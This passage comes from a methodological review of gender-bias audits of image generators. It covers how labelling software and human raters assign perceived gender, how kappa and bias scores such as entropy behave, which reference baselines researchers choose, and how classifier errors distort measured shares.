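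Cropping reduces the influence of the background. Given an uncropped image of a blurred figure in a kitchen, InternVL2 might answer "female" because of the kitchen. The study would then report that generators put women in kitchens, even though the stereotype came from the labelling software. Cropping also makes clear which person the question is about when an image shows several. Context inside the crop, such as an apron or a toolbelt, remains.

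The researchers then turned labels for people into labels for images. An image counted as male if it contained at least one man and no women, and as female if it contained at least one woman and no men. They removed images with no people, with only unclear figures, or with both a man and a woman. If fewer than 100 of the 200 images for a prompt and generator remained, they dropped that prompt for that generator. This left 2,293,295 images, about 71% of the total. These rules would exclude a picture of a male doctor treating a female patient, even though it shows who has which role.

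In a check of its labels, InternVL2 matched the human label for perceived gender on 228 of 229 photographs from VisoGender. This is good evidence that the model labels clear photographs of real people as human labellers do, but weaker evidence about generated figures, which can be distorted or ambiguous in ways that real photographs aren't.

The table gives the percentage of images labelled female for some of the most lopsided groups of prompts, averaged over the five generators.

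| Kind of prompt | Mostly women | Mostly men |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85% | Football 2%, mowing 3% |
| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Car-related places 7%, baseball grounds 7% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
| Occupations | Nursing 96%, social work and similar jobs 90% | Installation 0%, construction 1% |

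For most places and occupations, the generators drew men by default. The skew was milder for objects, where a typical prompt gave about 40% women. Among household tasks, laundry gave 68% women and washing dishes 66%, while working outside gave 5%. Some results did not follow a familiar stereotype. Prompts with musical instruments gave only 27% women, although people associate some instruments, such as the flute, with women.

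The researchers could compare the images with the US workforce for 365 of the occupations. In jobs where most workers are men, all five generators usually drew a larger majority of men. In jobs where most workers are women, the two Flux generators and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large more often exaggerated the majority, while the other two versions of Stable Diffusion more often reduced it. The rankings of prompts from most male to most female were very similar across generators, particularly for activities and occupations. Similar training data could explain this, as could a consistent tendency in the one model that labelled all the images.

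### How other recent audits put the question

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial generators from companies including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI. The scoring software was built to check whether an AI system follows a company's safety rules. To make it detect gender, Contreras gave it an invented rule: "Do not generate images in which the person performing the job is a man." An image that broke the rule was counted as showing a man, and one that passed was counted as not showing a man.

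The judging model could not answer "unclear", so "not a man" includes figures it couldn't place as well as women. Contreras had one person check 140 of the 965 images. That person's labels differed from the software's on five, typically because the gender cues were ambiguous, as when something hid the face. In such cases the person was more willing to guess. The 39% of images without a man may therefore include a few unclear figures, though probably too few to change the overall result.

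Contreras found men in 93.0% of the images for stereotypically male professions, 68.3% for neutral ones and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. The paper concludes that generators amplify the stereotypes found in real labour data. That holds for the male professions, where men make up about 81% of US workers, but not for the female ones, where men make up about 17% of workers and were slightly overrepresented in the images.

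*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) compares Stable Diffusion with four corrected versions of it. The researchers asked BLIP-2, a vision-language model, "What is the perceived gender of the person in this image?" for 17,000 images. The word "perceived" describes the aim more accurately than Girrbach and colleagues' wording, but the question doesn't offer "unclear" as an answer. In a separate check, three people labelled some of the images. If anyone was unsure or the three disagreed, the researchers generated replacements until all three agreed. This procedure excluded ambiguous figures, however many the generator produced.

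| Audit | Generators | Labelling software | Can it return "unclear"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girrbach and colleagues | Five open models | InternVL2-8B | Yes, but the final count leaves out images with only unclear figures |
| Contreras | 13 commercial models | Automated judge | No, only "man" or "not a man" |
| Balestrio | GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | DeepFace | No |
| Gupta and Brown | Four versions of Stable Diffusion, and GPT Image 1 | DeepFace | No |
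| *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* | Stable Diffusion and corrected versions | BLIP-2 | The question doesn't offer it |

None of the five papers reports the share of figures whose gender was unclear alongside the shares of men and women. With DeepFace, researchers would have to set their own threshold for calling a face unclear, but with a vision-language model they only need to add "unclear" as a possible answer to the question.

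### When the generator and the judge share a component

Seshadri and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which they note use CLIP's text encoder to encode the prompt that guides the picture. When CLIP then labels the result, it compares the picture with vectors for "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", which come from a text encoder of the same kind.

Suppose the encoder that the generator shares with CLIP links "man" with beards more strongly than most people do. The generator would tend to draw a beard when asked for a man, and CLIP would treat the beard as strong evidence of a man. The label would then almost always match the requested gender, partly because both models overstate the link between men and beards. A researcher might mistake this agreement for proof that the labels are accurate.

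With a neutral prompt, the shared encoder could distort the count. If it places "doctor" close to "man", the generator will tend to draw doctors with features that viewers associate with men. CLIP will label most of those figures as viewers would. But if the generator draws an androgynous doctor, the white coat and stethoscope may lead CLIP to label the figure "man". The count would then include more male doctors than viewers see, overstating the bias the researcher wants to measure.

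Two models can also have the same gender bias without sharing a component if they were trained on the same images. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often men and women appear in LAION-400M alongside particular words. These counts alone predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in both CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on that collection. Using a vision-language model to assign the labels doesn't guarantee independence either, since some, such as BLIP-2, take their image encoder from a CLIP-type model.

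A researcher can test for the problem by labelling the same generated images with CLIP and with a classifier of different origin, such as FairFace, then repeating the comparison on ordinary photographs. If the two programs agree on the photographs but not on the generated images, the shared component is one possible cause, and human labels for the disputed images would help show which program is wrong. Even identifying a shared component is difficult for the commercial generators that Contreras tested, because their makers publish little about how they work and Contreras's description of the scoring doesn't name the model used.

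## How people assign a gender label

Some researchers sort the generated faces by gender themselves or pay other people to do it. Others use software and check a sample of its labels against human labels, as Girrbach and colleagues did with the VisoGender photographs.

In a check like this, the human label counts as correct by definition. Suppose a researcher tests a classifier on 100 generated faces, ten of which are androgynous, and the raters label all ten "man." If the classifier labels five of the ten "woman" and agrees with the raters on every other face, it scores 95%. Its five "errors" are disagreements with the raters about what a man looks like. Because the faces don't belong to real people who could correct the raters, the researcher can only ask more raters.

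### Faces of engineers who don't exist

In an early study of this kind, *Imagining an Engineer*, Jain, Manikonda and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN on headshots of engineering researchers to see whether it would worsen an existing gender imbalance. They took the photographs from eight US university directories and Google Scholar, and cropped each one to the face. They widened the crops because the first ones often cut off the ears, neck and front hair, which they considered essential for recognising gender. They therefore decided which features show gender before any rater saw a face.

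Sixty paid workers on Mechanical Turk judged 60 of the real photographs and 60 generated faces. Each worker saw 30 faces, either all real or all generated, and labeled each one as having mostly masculine features, mostly feminine features, or neither. Fifteen workers judged each face, and at least eight had to agree before it counted as masculine or feminine.

By this rule, 10 of the 60 real photographs (16.67%) had mostly feminine features, compared with 3 of the 59 generated faces (5.08%). These counts are so small that it is hard to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

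*A Study on Generative Adversarial Networks Exacerbating Social Data Bias*, a master's thesis by Jain (2020), gives the fullest account of a second study, which used more photographs and more raters. The researchers trained the same type of GAN, DCGAN, on 17,245 headshots from 47 universities, repeating the training three times from different random starting points. They kept the answers of 114 workers, each of whom had labelled 50 faces from either the real photographs or one of the three generated sets. By majority vote, the workers labelled 20% of the real photographs as feminine, compared with an average of 6.67% of the generated faces. A statistical test put the probability of such a low share arising by chance at about 1%.

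Jain attributes the drop to mode collapse, a failure in which a GAN learns to produce only some of the kinds of picture in its training data. The generator is trained to make faces that pass as real and is not penalized for leaving out rarer kinds, such as women's faces in a dataset that is mostly men.

Some newer GANs include features intended to prevent mode collapse. Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) tested two of them, AdaGAN and ProGAN, in *Imperfect ImaGANation*. They report that both also under-represented women compared with the real photographs, and conclude that the newer designs could not completely correct the problem.

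### When people and software disagree

Jain also ran Microsoft's gender classifier on 1,000 images from each set, including two further training runs. The software classified 16.5% of the real photographs and 11.38% of the generated faces as feminine. This is a drop of less than a third, compared with about two-thirds in the raters' labels.

Sampling error could explain this gap. The raters judged only 50 images from each set, and a result of 6.67% in 150 generated faces is compatible with a true share of about 4% to 12%, a range that includes the software's figure.

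The raters may also have leaned toward "masculine" when a face was unclear. The generated faces were only 64 pixels wide and didn't look like photographs. Every one got at least three "masculine" votes, even those that the majority called feminine. Jain suggests that the GAN may have generated women less convincingly because its training data included fewer of them, or that people may fall back on a default when a face is ambiguous.

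Jain thinks the second explanation may be wrong because raters rarely chose "neither", with no more than four choosing it for any face. But someone who sees men by default would label an unclear face "masculine" rather than "neither". The experiments with genderless drawings described earlier found this default even though participants could say they didn't know. Both explanations therefore remain possible, and each could account for part of the raters' lower count.

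Jain and colleagues write that "neither gender nor race can be ascertained from appearance" and say they oppose using facial data to classify social characteristics. They used raters' gender labels, which they call a crude metric, to illustrate how GANs can amplify an imbalance. This use is consistent with their views as long as readers take the percentages to describe how the faces looked to the raters.

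### What kappa measures

Researchers often report how well raters agreed using a statistic called kappa. The simplest alternative is the percentage of cases in which two raters gave the same answer, but that number can be high for uninteresting reasons. If 90% of all answers are "masculine", two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

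$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer, averaged over all the faces, and $P_e$ is the share who would agree by chance, given the overall mix of answers. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

In the 2018 study, Jain and colleagues found a high kappa (0.765) for gendered features. They also report that no face got 13 or more "feminine" votes from its 15 raters. Kappa can still be high because it covers all the faces, and most of them looked masculine.

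Suppose, as an invented example, that all 15 raters call 106 faces masculine, and that 13 other faces each get 12 "feminine" votes and 3 "masculine" votes. For each of those 13 faces, 69 of the 105 possible pairs of raters agree. Averaged over all 119 faces, $P$ is 0.9625. "Masculine" makes up 91.3% of all votes, so $P_e$ is 0.8405. Kappa is then 0.1220 divided by 0.1595, or 0.765, even though no face got more than 12 "feminine" votes. A high overall kappa can hide disagreement about the smaller group, which is the most important group in a study of missing women. Researchers could avoid this by reporting how the votes split for each face.

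The same raters agreed much less about whether a face's skin was white or non-white, with a kappa of 0.326. Jain and colleagues conclude that skin colour was harder to judge. One likely reason is that skin colour varies continuously and looks different under different lighting, so each rater has to decide where "white" ends. Facial features also range gradually from masculine to feminine, but the raters seem to have put the boundary between the two in similar places.

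### Agreement can come from a shared norm

Suppose 15 raters look at a photograph of Sam, the nonbinary doctor with cropped hair and a tie, and all choose "mostly masculine features" because they share a norm about hair and ties. The label correctly describes how Sam looks to them, but it is wrong as a statement of Sam's gender identity, even though all 15 raters agree.

Agreement among raters is therefore good evidence of perceived gender, at least for people like them. If a researcher claims that viewers will see few women among the engineers a generator depicts, the viewers' gender norms are part of what the researcher wants to measure. But agreement can't show that the labels are free of gender norms, because a norm shared by all the raters produces the same high kappa as a fact they can all see.

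As noted earlier, raters agree more easily when a generator draws people stereotypically. They may also agree more easily when the faces are attractive. *My Kind of Woman* (Doh and Karagianni, 2024) draws on "averageness theory", which links how attractive a face is to how well people can tell its gender. Weinmann and colleagues noticed that only Midjourney, of the three generators they tested, produced anyone who departed from current beauty standards. If conventionally attractive faces are easier to sort by gender, raters have an easier task with generated faces than they would with ordinary people.

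### How the instructions and voting rules affect the count

Researchers who label generated faces by hand make very different choices about who labels them and which answers to allow.

| Study | Who labelled | Possible answers | Labels for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 2018 | Paid online workers | Mostly masculine, mostly feminine, neither | 15 |
| Jain, 2020 | Paid online workers | Mostly masculine, mostly feminine, neither | About 25 to 30 |
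| Cozot | The study's authors | Male, female | Not stated; a vote if a mask or cap hid the cues |
| Weinmann and colleagues | The study's first author | Woman, man | One, plus a second for a fifth of the images |
| Cordero and colleagues | One researcher | Male, female; unclear images excluded | One |

The wording of the question can change the answer. A rater may have no doubt that a face with a strong jaw and heavy brows is a woman's, and still say that its features are mostly masculine. Asking about features could therefore lead raters to label fewer faces as women than asking whether the picture shows a woman. To answer the question about features, raters also need to know which features are masculine, and the question did not define them.

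Offering "neither" as a third answer helps only if raters understand when to use it. In 2018, Jain and colleagues mixed pictures of a bottle and a chair in with the faces to catch workers who weren't paying attention. The correct answer for both was "neither", so some workers may have concluded that it was for things that aren't faces and been less likely to use it for androgynous faces. The 2020 study used photographs of the actors Scarlett Johansson and Idris Elba instead, and raters still seldom chose "neither", so the bottle and chair were probably not the main reason.

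The voting rule matters too, because a simple majority hides close votes, as it did for FairFace. Jain and colleagues argue that they would have reached the same conclusion with any threshold. But if they had required 13 votes, no face would have counted as feminine, and they could not have compared the share of women.

When only one person labels the faces, readers can't tell which ones were hard to classify. In *Unveiling Bias*, by Cordero, Zhao and colleagues, one researcher labelled 2,800 images from DALL-E 3 and left out the few whose gender was unclear. The paper's tables give identical figures for maids and mechanics. Both groups are 88.9% women, and their percentages match in each of six racial categories. Such an exact match is unlikely, so one job's figures may be a copying error. The researchers published their images and labels, so others can check.

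### When researchers label their own images

Cozot and three colleagues labelled the largest hand-sorted set in the table themselves. They generated 15,000 images, 100 for each combination of six generators, five hospital professions and five prompt wordings. They replaced 68 images that showed either nobody or both a man and a woman. They labelled all 3,000 nurses as women, and all the surgeons from three of the generators as men.

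They report finding no androgynous figures, but they sorted every figure as male or female and don't describe what would have counted as androgynous. The finding fits the raters' reluctance to answer "neither" in the engineering studies, though it is weaker evidence than independent votes would be. If several people had labelled each image separately, split votes would have revealed ambiguous figures even without a category for them.

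When surgical masks and caps hid some of the usual cues, the authors voted, and every vote was unanimous. They may have relied partly on expectation, since someone who has just sorted hundreds of male surgeons from one generator may assume that the next masked surgeon is also a man. But these cases were rare, so they probably didn't change the totals much.

Weinmann and colleagues' study is a useful test of whether researchers' expectations influence their labels. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and methods beforehand, and their first hypothesis was that men would outnumber women. Of their 1,344 images, 576 came from prompts that named no gender and needed a label. Weinmann labelled the images and found far more women than men for the plain prompt "person". If the hypothesis influenced the labels, it did not influence them enough to produce the expected result.

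The two coders agreed on every image they both labelled, but there were only about 115 of these, so they could still disagree on as many as 2 or 3% of the full set. Weinmann and colleagues used only two categories because they thought it hardly feasible to recognise a trans or nonbinary person by sight.

### Do different raters give different labels?

None of the studies in the table breaks its labels down by the raters' gender, culture or beliefs. Three of them relied on researchers from a single university. The engineering studies used a larger group, but the selection favoured people who answer as the researcher expects. The workers needed a "master" rating, which they earn when previous clients approve their work. In 2020, Jain also discarded the answers of 18 workers who failed the check with the two actors, which expected "mostly feminine" for Johansson and "mostly masculine" for Elba.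 This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but it would also remove anyone who sincerely disagreed about which features are masculine or feminine.

In the pronoun experiments described earlier, people who were more open to nonbinary gender used more gender-neutral pronouns for the faces they saw. This is the best evidence that raters' beliefs matter, but the effect could be smaller when raters choose between "man" and "woman". It is probably smallest for the strongly gendered figures that current generators tend to draw. Researchers could measure the effect by having groups of raters from different countries and with different views about gender label the same generated faces, then comparing the counts. They would need to include enough ambiguous faces, because the groups' counts won't differ on faces that everyone labels the same way.

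## How labels become a bias score, and what errors do to it

Once every face has a gender label, researchers combine the labels into a bias score to compare prompts and generators. They use several formulas, which can rank the same generators differently. Labelling mistakes also change the score, often by more than you would expect from the classifier's overall accuracy.

### The main formulas

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, used a signed score for single prompts. If the images for a prompt show $m$ men and $w$ women, the score is

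$$S=\frac{m-w}{m+w}$$

The score is 1 if all the figures are men, −1 if all are women, and 0 if the numbers are equal. The invented set of 17 male and 3 female doctors scores 14/20, or 0.7. A set of 8 men and 12 women scores −0.2.

For a whole generator, Lyu and colleagues dropped the sign and averaged over all $K$ prompts:

$$B=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{|m_i-w_i|}{m_i+w_i}$$

The bias score $B$ drops the sign of each prompt's score before averaging, so opposite skews don't cancel out. A generator that draws only men as engineers and only women as nurses has signed scores of 1 and −1, which average to 0, but its $B$ is 1 because each prompt is as skewed as it can be.

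Other researchers pool the faces from all prompts before they calculate anything. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) does this with a "deviation ratio", which for two genders equals $|m-w|/(m+w)$ over all the faces. Pooling can hide a lack of variety within each picture. In the paper, one existing method for diversifying pictures of groups cut the deviation ratio for race from 0.748 to 0.079, but it did so by pushing everyone in a picture toward the same group. Variety within each picture, measured over combinations of race and gender, fell from 0.524 to 0.285.

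A third formula is Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next label is. If a share $s$ of the figures are women, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

Entropy is 0 when all the figures have the same gender and 1 when the split is even, so here a higher number means more balance. The two scales also differ in the middle of their range.

| Men | Women | $\lvert m-w\rvert/(m+w)$ | Entropy |
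|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 85% | 15% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The generator draws more than twice as many men as women, but a reader who sees its entropy of 0.88 might think it is close to balanced.

Chance also affects the absolute score. A balanced generator usually won't produce exactly ten men and ten women in a batch of 20, and an imbalance in either direction counts as bias. Its score would average about 0.18 with 20 images per prompt and about 0.08 with 100.

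Lyu and colleagues used 20 images per prompt and report that only 6 of their 300 sets were evenly split. A balanced generator would produce an exact tie only about 18% of the time, so that count makes the generators look somewhat more biased than they are. The signed scores are better evidence of bias, because 269 of the 300 sets scored above 0.2 or below −0.2, and only about a quarter would do so by chance.

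### What counts as unbiased

In all these formulas, an even split is the ideal. Gupta and Brown calculated one such score, the distance in percentage points between the share of men and 50%. They also calculated the gap between the share of women in the images and in the US workforce. The table gives the average of each measure over their 20 occupations.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Distance from an even split | Gap from the US workforce |
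|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (oldest) | 28.9 | −27.1 |
| 2.1 | 31.5 | −27.6 |
| XL | 32.5 | −31.2 |
| 3 Medium (newest) | 29.1 | −20.4 |

Whether the newest version counts as fairer than the oldest depends partly on the reference distribution. It is no better than the oldest when compared with an even split, but it is clearly the best of the four when compared with the workforce, probably because it drew more women in jobs that women mostly do. For example, if a generator goes from 45% women to 85% in pictures of an occupation that is 90% female, its gap from the workforce shrinks from 45 points to 5, while its gap from an even split grows from 5 points to 35.

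Researchers who use an even split as the baseline assume that pictures should show men and women equally often whatever the job, and that two gender categories are enough. This baseline needs no outside data, so they can apply it to prompts such as "a happy person", for which no official statistics exist.

Using the workforce share as the baseline assumes that a generator should reproduce the present world, including any imbalance that discrimination has produced. The researcher also has to choose a country, a year and a job category. Gupta and Brown explain that the job category can be hard to choose. US statistics have no category for "cleaner". Women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but about 89% of maids and housekeepers, so the researchers used a weighted average of 46%. In the generators' images of cleaners, 8–20% were women. That is 26–38 percentage points below the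 average, but only 9–21 points below the share for janitors and building cleaners.

The result for "scientist" is less robust. The official category is 48% female, and the generators drew 1–18% women. But Gupta and Brown note that only about 20% of physicists are women. If the generators mostly drew people who look like physicists, the gap could be as small as 2 points, which is well within the margin of error for 100 images.

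Seshadri and colleagues used a third reference, the generator's own training data. Their amplification score is

$$A=|g-50|-|t-50|$$

where $g$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $t$ the percentage in the training images. For engineers, Seshadri and colleagues found 10% women in the generated images and 25% in the training images, so the amplification was 40 − 25, or 15 points. Captions that omit gender, as the test prompts do, accompanied only 10% women, which reduces the amplification to zero. Over all occupations, the average fell from 12.57 points to 4.35 when they compared the output only with captions that resembled the prompts and didn't mention gender. This reference is useful for finding where a bias comes from. It can't show that the output is acceptable, because a generator that copied a very lopsided collection exactly would get a perfect score.

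In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field and found the targets researchers choose "largely undefended". They argue that an even gender split and the workforce share both rest on a value judgement that researchers should state.

The survey also found that few studies specify how far a generator may be from the target and still count as fair. Without such a limit, developers can present any reduction in the gap as success. Naik and Nushi, who did use a limit, found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures.

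Users seem to prefer pictures that match the gender proportions they believe are real. In a study by Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, 719 Americans estimated the share of men or women in six categories, including CEOs, nurses and thieves. Each then looked at 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people from one category, ranging from no women to ten, and judged which mix was appropriate. In every category, the average answer differed significantly from an even split and was close to participants' estimates of the real share. In three categories, it didn't differ significantly from those estimates.

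The participants had estimated the real shares first, which may have led some to repeat their estimates. The researchers tried to prevent this by mixing in nine unrelated questions. The result also supports *perceived* reality, which can differ from the real shares. Richter and colleagues add that users' preferences don't determine what is ethically appropriate.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI published gender figures in March 2025, in the system card for GPT-4o's image generator. It tested under-specified prompts for single people, such as "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. It compared the results with those of its older generator, DALL·E 3.

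| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Single people: share of men | 86% | 79% |
| Single people: entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Single people: prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Groups: share of men | 61% | 56% |
| Groups: entropy | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Groups: prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 95% | 100% |

The first two rows seem to conflict, because a split of 79% men and 21% women has an entropy of 0.74, far above the reported 0.27. OpenAI most likely calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. That would fit the numbers, but the card doesn't specify the method.

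If 54% of prompts gave only one gender, those prompts each have an entropy of 0, and the other 46% must average about 0.59 for the overall average to be 0.27. A split of 86% to 14% has about that entropy. For example, out of 100 prompts, 39 might give only men, 15 only women, and 46 a mix with 86% men. The overall share of men would then be 79%, as reported.

The low entropy means that for more than half of the single-person prompts, a user who asked 20 times would get the same gender every time, which can't be seen from the overall share. The measure in the third row is cruder, because a prompt that gives one woman and 19 men counts the same as one that gives ten of each. It also depends on the number of images per prompt. A prompt that produces women 5% of the time has a 64% chance of producing at least one woman in 20 images and a 99% chance in 100.

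OpenAI says it will use higher entropy as a key measure of progress. Entropy is highest at an even split, so in practice the company treats any move toward half and half as an improvement, even though it writes that the data don't imply a single "correct" balance. This could conflict with another aim in the card, to match pictures more closely to the user's location. In a place where 90% of nurses are women, pictures that reflected the local workforce would have an entropy of only 0.47 for nurses.

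The card describes the tests as automated but doesn't name the software that assigned the gender labels. It cites FairFace under the heading for race but not the one for gender. Outsiders can't correct the 79% for labelling errors without knowing the method and its accuracy on men and women.

They can't follow the trend either, because OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 leave out even the two measures the company had chosen to track its progress.

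### How labelling errors change the count

Let $p$ be the true share of women in a set of images, which here means the share that human raters would find. A classifier labels a share $a$ of the women correctly and a share $b$ of the men correctly. The faces it labels "woman" are the women it gets right, $pa$, plus the men it gets wrong, $(1-p)(1-b)$. The measured share of women, $q$, is therefore

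$$q=pa+(1-p)(1-b)$$

Lyu and colleagues found that FairFace correctly labelled 88.26% of the women and 98.69% of the men in their generated images. Suppose it labels 1,000 faces, 300 of them women's.

| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 265 | 35 | 300 |
| Men | 9 | 691 | 700 |
| Total | 274 | 726 | 1,000 |

The measured share of women is 27.4%, while the true share is 30%. The true imbalance is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and the measured imbalance is 0.726 − 0.274 ≈ 0.45. FairFace labels nearly 96% of these faces correctly, but the bias score is still 13% too high.

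The same accuracies can also make the score too low, depending on how many women the generator draws.

| True share of women | Measured share | True imbalance | Measured imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 27.4% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 44.8% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 62.2% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 79.6% | 0.80 | 0.59 |

When 10% of the faces are women, FairFace mislabels as many women as men, so the errors cancel. Above 10%, it labels more women as men than men as women, so its count of women is too low. This exaggerates the bias for a prompt that gives mostly men, such as "a lawyer", and understates it for one that gives mostly women, such as "a nurse". A generator that drew exactly 50% women would be measured at 44.8% and would fail a test that allowed a deviation of 5 percentage points.

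Errors have the largest effect on OpenAI's count of prompts that give more than one gender, because a single mistake in 20 images can change the result. If mistakes are independent, a classifier as accurate as FairFace would mislabel at least one image in a set of 20 men 23% of the time, and at least one in a set of 20 women 92% of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how accurate its classifier was, but some of the 46% of prompts it counted as giving more than one gender could have given only one.

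The formula can also show how much a published result depends on the classifier. In Gupta and Brown's check of 50 images, one researcher agreed with 48 of DeepFace's labels. They acknowledge that the sample is small, and they don't give separate figures for men and women. They argue, correctly, that only an implausibly large error could explain their main result of 76.4% men. If the true split were even, DeepFace would have to mislabel more than half of the women as men to produce that figure.

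Their finding about historically female occupations is less secure. DeepFace labelled 57.6% of the figures in these occupations as men. If it were as accurate as FairFace, the true share would be about 53%, still a majority. But in tests by Lyu and colleagues, the classifier Face++ correctly labelled only 77.06% of women and 98.12% of men. If DeepFace had those accuracies, the true share of men would be only about 46%. A check of 50 images is too small to rule this out.

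### Correcting the estimate

If a researcher knows $a$ and $b$, the formula can be solved for the true share:

$$p=\frac{q-(1-b)}{a+b-1}$$

In the FairFace example, this is (0.274 − 0.0131) / 0.8695, which gives back the original 30%. The denominator shrinks as the classifier gets worse, so dividing by it magnifies small errors in $q$. If $a+b$ is 1, the classifier is equally likely to label a woman's face and a man's face "woman", so no correction is possible.

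*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) brought this correction into the testing of image generators as CLEAM, short for "classifier error-aware measurement". Earlier researchers had assumed that an accurate classifier's errors were too small to matter.

To check this, Teo and two colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. The workers labeled 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces as women. A classifier that was right for 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men put the share at 61.0%, and the correction raised it to 63.8%. This reduced the error from 4.98% of the workers' figure to 0.62%.

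Labeling errors distort the bias score more than the share of women. With 64.2% women, the true imbalance is 0.284, but the uncorrected figure of 61.0% gives only 0.22, which is 23% too low. A weaker classifier, which correctly labeled 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, measured 53.2% women, so StyleGAN2 looked almost balanced. The correction raised that estimate to 63.6%.

Teo and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval, which reflects sampling error, for the better classifier's uncorrected estimate. It ran from 60.2% to 61.8% and excluded the true value. More images would have narrowed this interval without correcting the estimate. The corrected interval, 62.9% to 64.6%, included the true value.

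Teo and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on earlier claims of progress. One earlier method had reported a 2.35% improvement in fairness, less than the 4.98% error they found. This comparison may overstate the problem. If a classifier is equally accurate on the pictures from two generators, its errors shrink the measured difference between the generators by a fixed proportion, 13% with FairFace's accuracies. A small improvement would therefore look smaller but not disappear. The doubt is justified if the new method also changed how the faces looked, because the classifier might then be more accurate on one generator's faces than on the other's.

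CLEAM was also tested on Stable Diffusion, with CLIP as the classifier. For the prompt "a photo with the face of an individual", CLIP labelled 20.3% of the faces as women, while human labellers had found 18.6%. CLEAM's corrected estimate was 18.7%, which reduced the reported error from 9.14% to 0.05%. The CLIP accuracies printed in the paper would give 18.3% instead, so the match may be less exact than it looks, but 18.3% is still closer to the human figure than the uncorrected 20.3%.

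The correction is accurate only if the values of $a$ and $b$ are. Teo and two colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy on photographs of real celebrities and got 99.8% for women and 97.5% for men. They found that accuracy on real photographs was a good substitute for accuracy on generated ones. On the generated images Lyu and colleagues used, however, CLIP correctly labelled 97.45% of men but only 90.15% of women. With these last two accuracies, the correction would have left the estimate of 20.3% unchanged. The two studies used different pictures and raters, so each set of figures may be right for its own images. A researcher should therefore measure $a$ and $b$ on a hand-labelled sample from the generator being tested, with enough women and men to estimate each value separately.

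Even then, $a$ and $b$ are averages. A classifier may, for example, mislabel women with short hair more often than other women, and some prompts may produce more women with short hair. Using the overall accuracies to correct each prompt's score can then leave individual scores wrong.

### Seven classifiers on the same images

Lyu and colleagues compared seven gender classifiers on the same 6,000 images. They wrote 100 prompts, each combining "a photo of one real person" with a word or phrase for a profession, personality, activity, object or place. They then made 20 images per prompt with each of Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0.

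Two annotators labelled every image and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86. They labelled 63.5% of the images male and 24.0% female. The remaining 12.5% were "low-quality", meaning an annotator could not determine a gender, for example because the image showed nobody, several people or someone's back.

The bias scores calculated from the annotators' labels were 0.752 for Stable Diffusion XL, 0.730 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.631 for Dreamlike. The table shows how the classifiers compared with the annotators. An image is "clear" if the annotators gave it a gender. The last column is the percentage by which each classifier's bias score for Dreamlike was too high or too low.

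| Classifier | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men | Clear images kept | Low-quality images removed | Error in Dreamlike's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.15% | 97.45% | 100% | 0% | −4.91% |
| CLIP-Prob | 94.27% | 99.72% | 19.06% | 98.13% | +26.95% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 37.38% | 96.47% | 66.20% | 45.13% | +13.80% |
| BLIP-2 | 88.33% | 98.82% | 63.70% | 38.32% | +4.91% |
| Face++ | 77.06% | 98.12% | 97.94% | 71.24% | −5.87% |
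| MiVOLO | 81.44% | 98.80% | 98.90% | 14.95% | −2.85% |
| FairFace | 88.26% | 98.69% | 98.44% | 71.56% | −5.55% |

All seven were more accurate on men than on women. Overall accuracy hides this when most of the figures are men. Face++, for example, was 91.58% accurate overall but mislabelled nearly a quarter of the women.

CLIP-Prob, which applies the 90% cut-off that Seshadri and colleagues used with CLIP, had the highest accuracy and the worst bias scores. It discarded 4,244 clear images, or 80.9%, and raised Dreamlike's score from 0.631 to 0.801. Dreamlike was the least biased of the three generators by the annotators' labels, but more biased than Stable Diffusion 3 by CLIP-Prob's.

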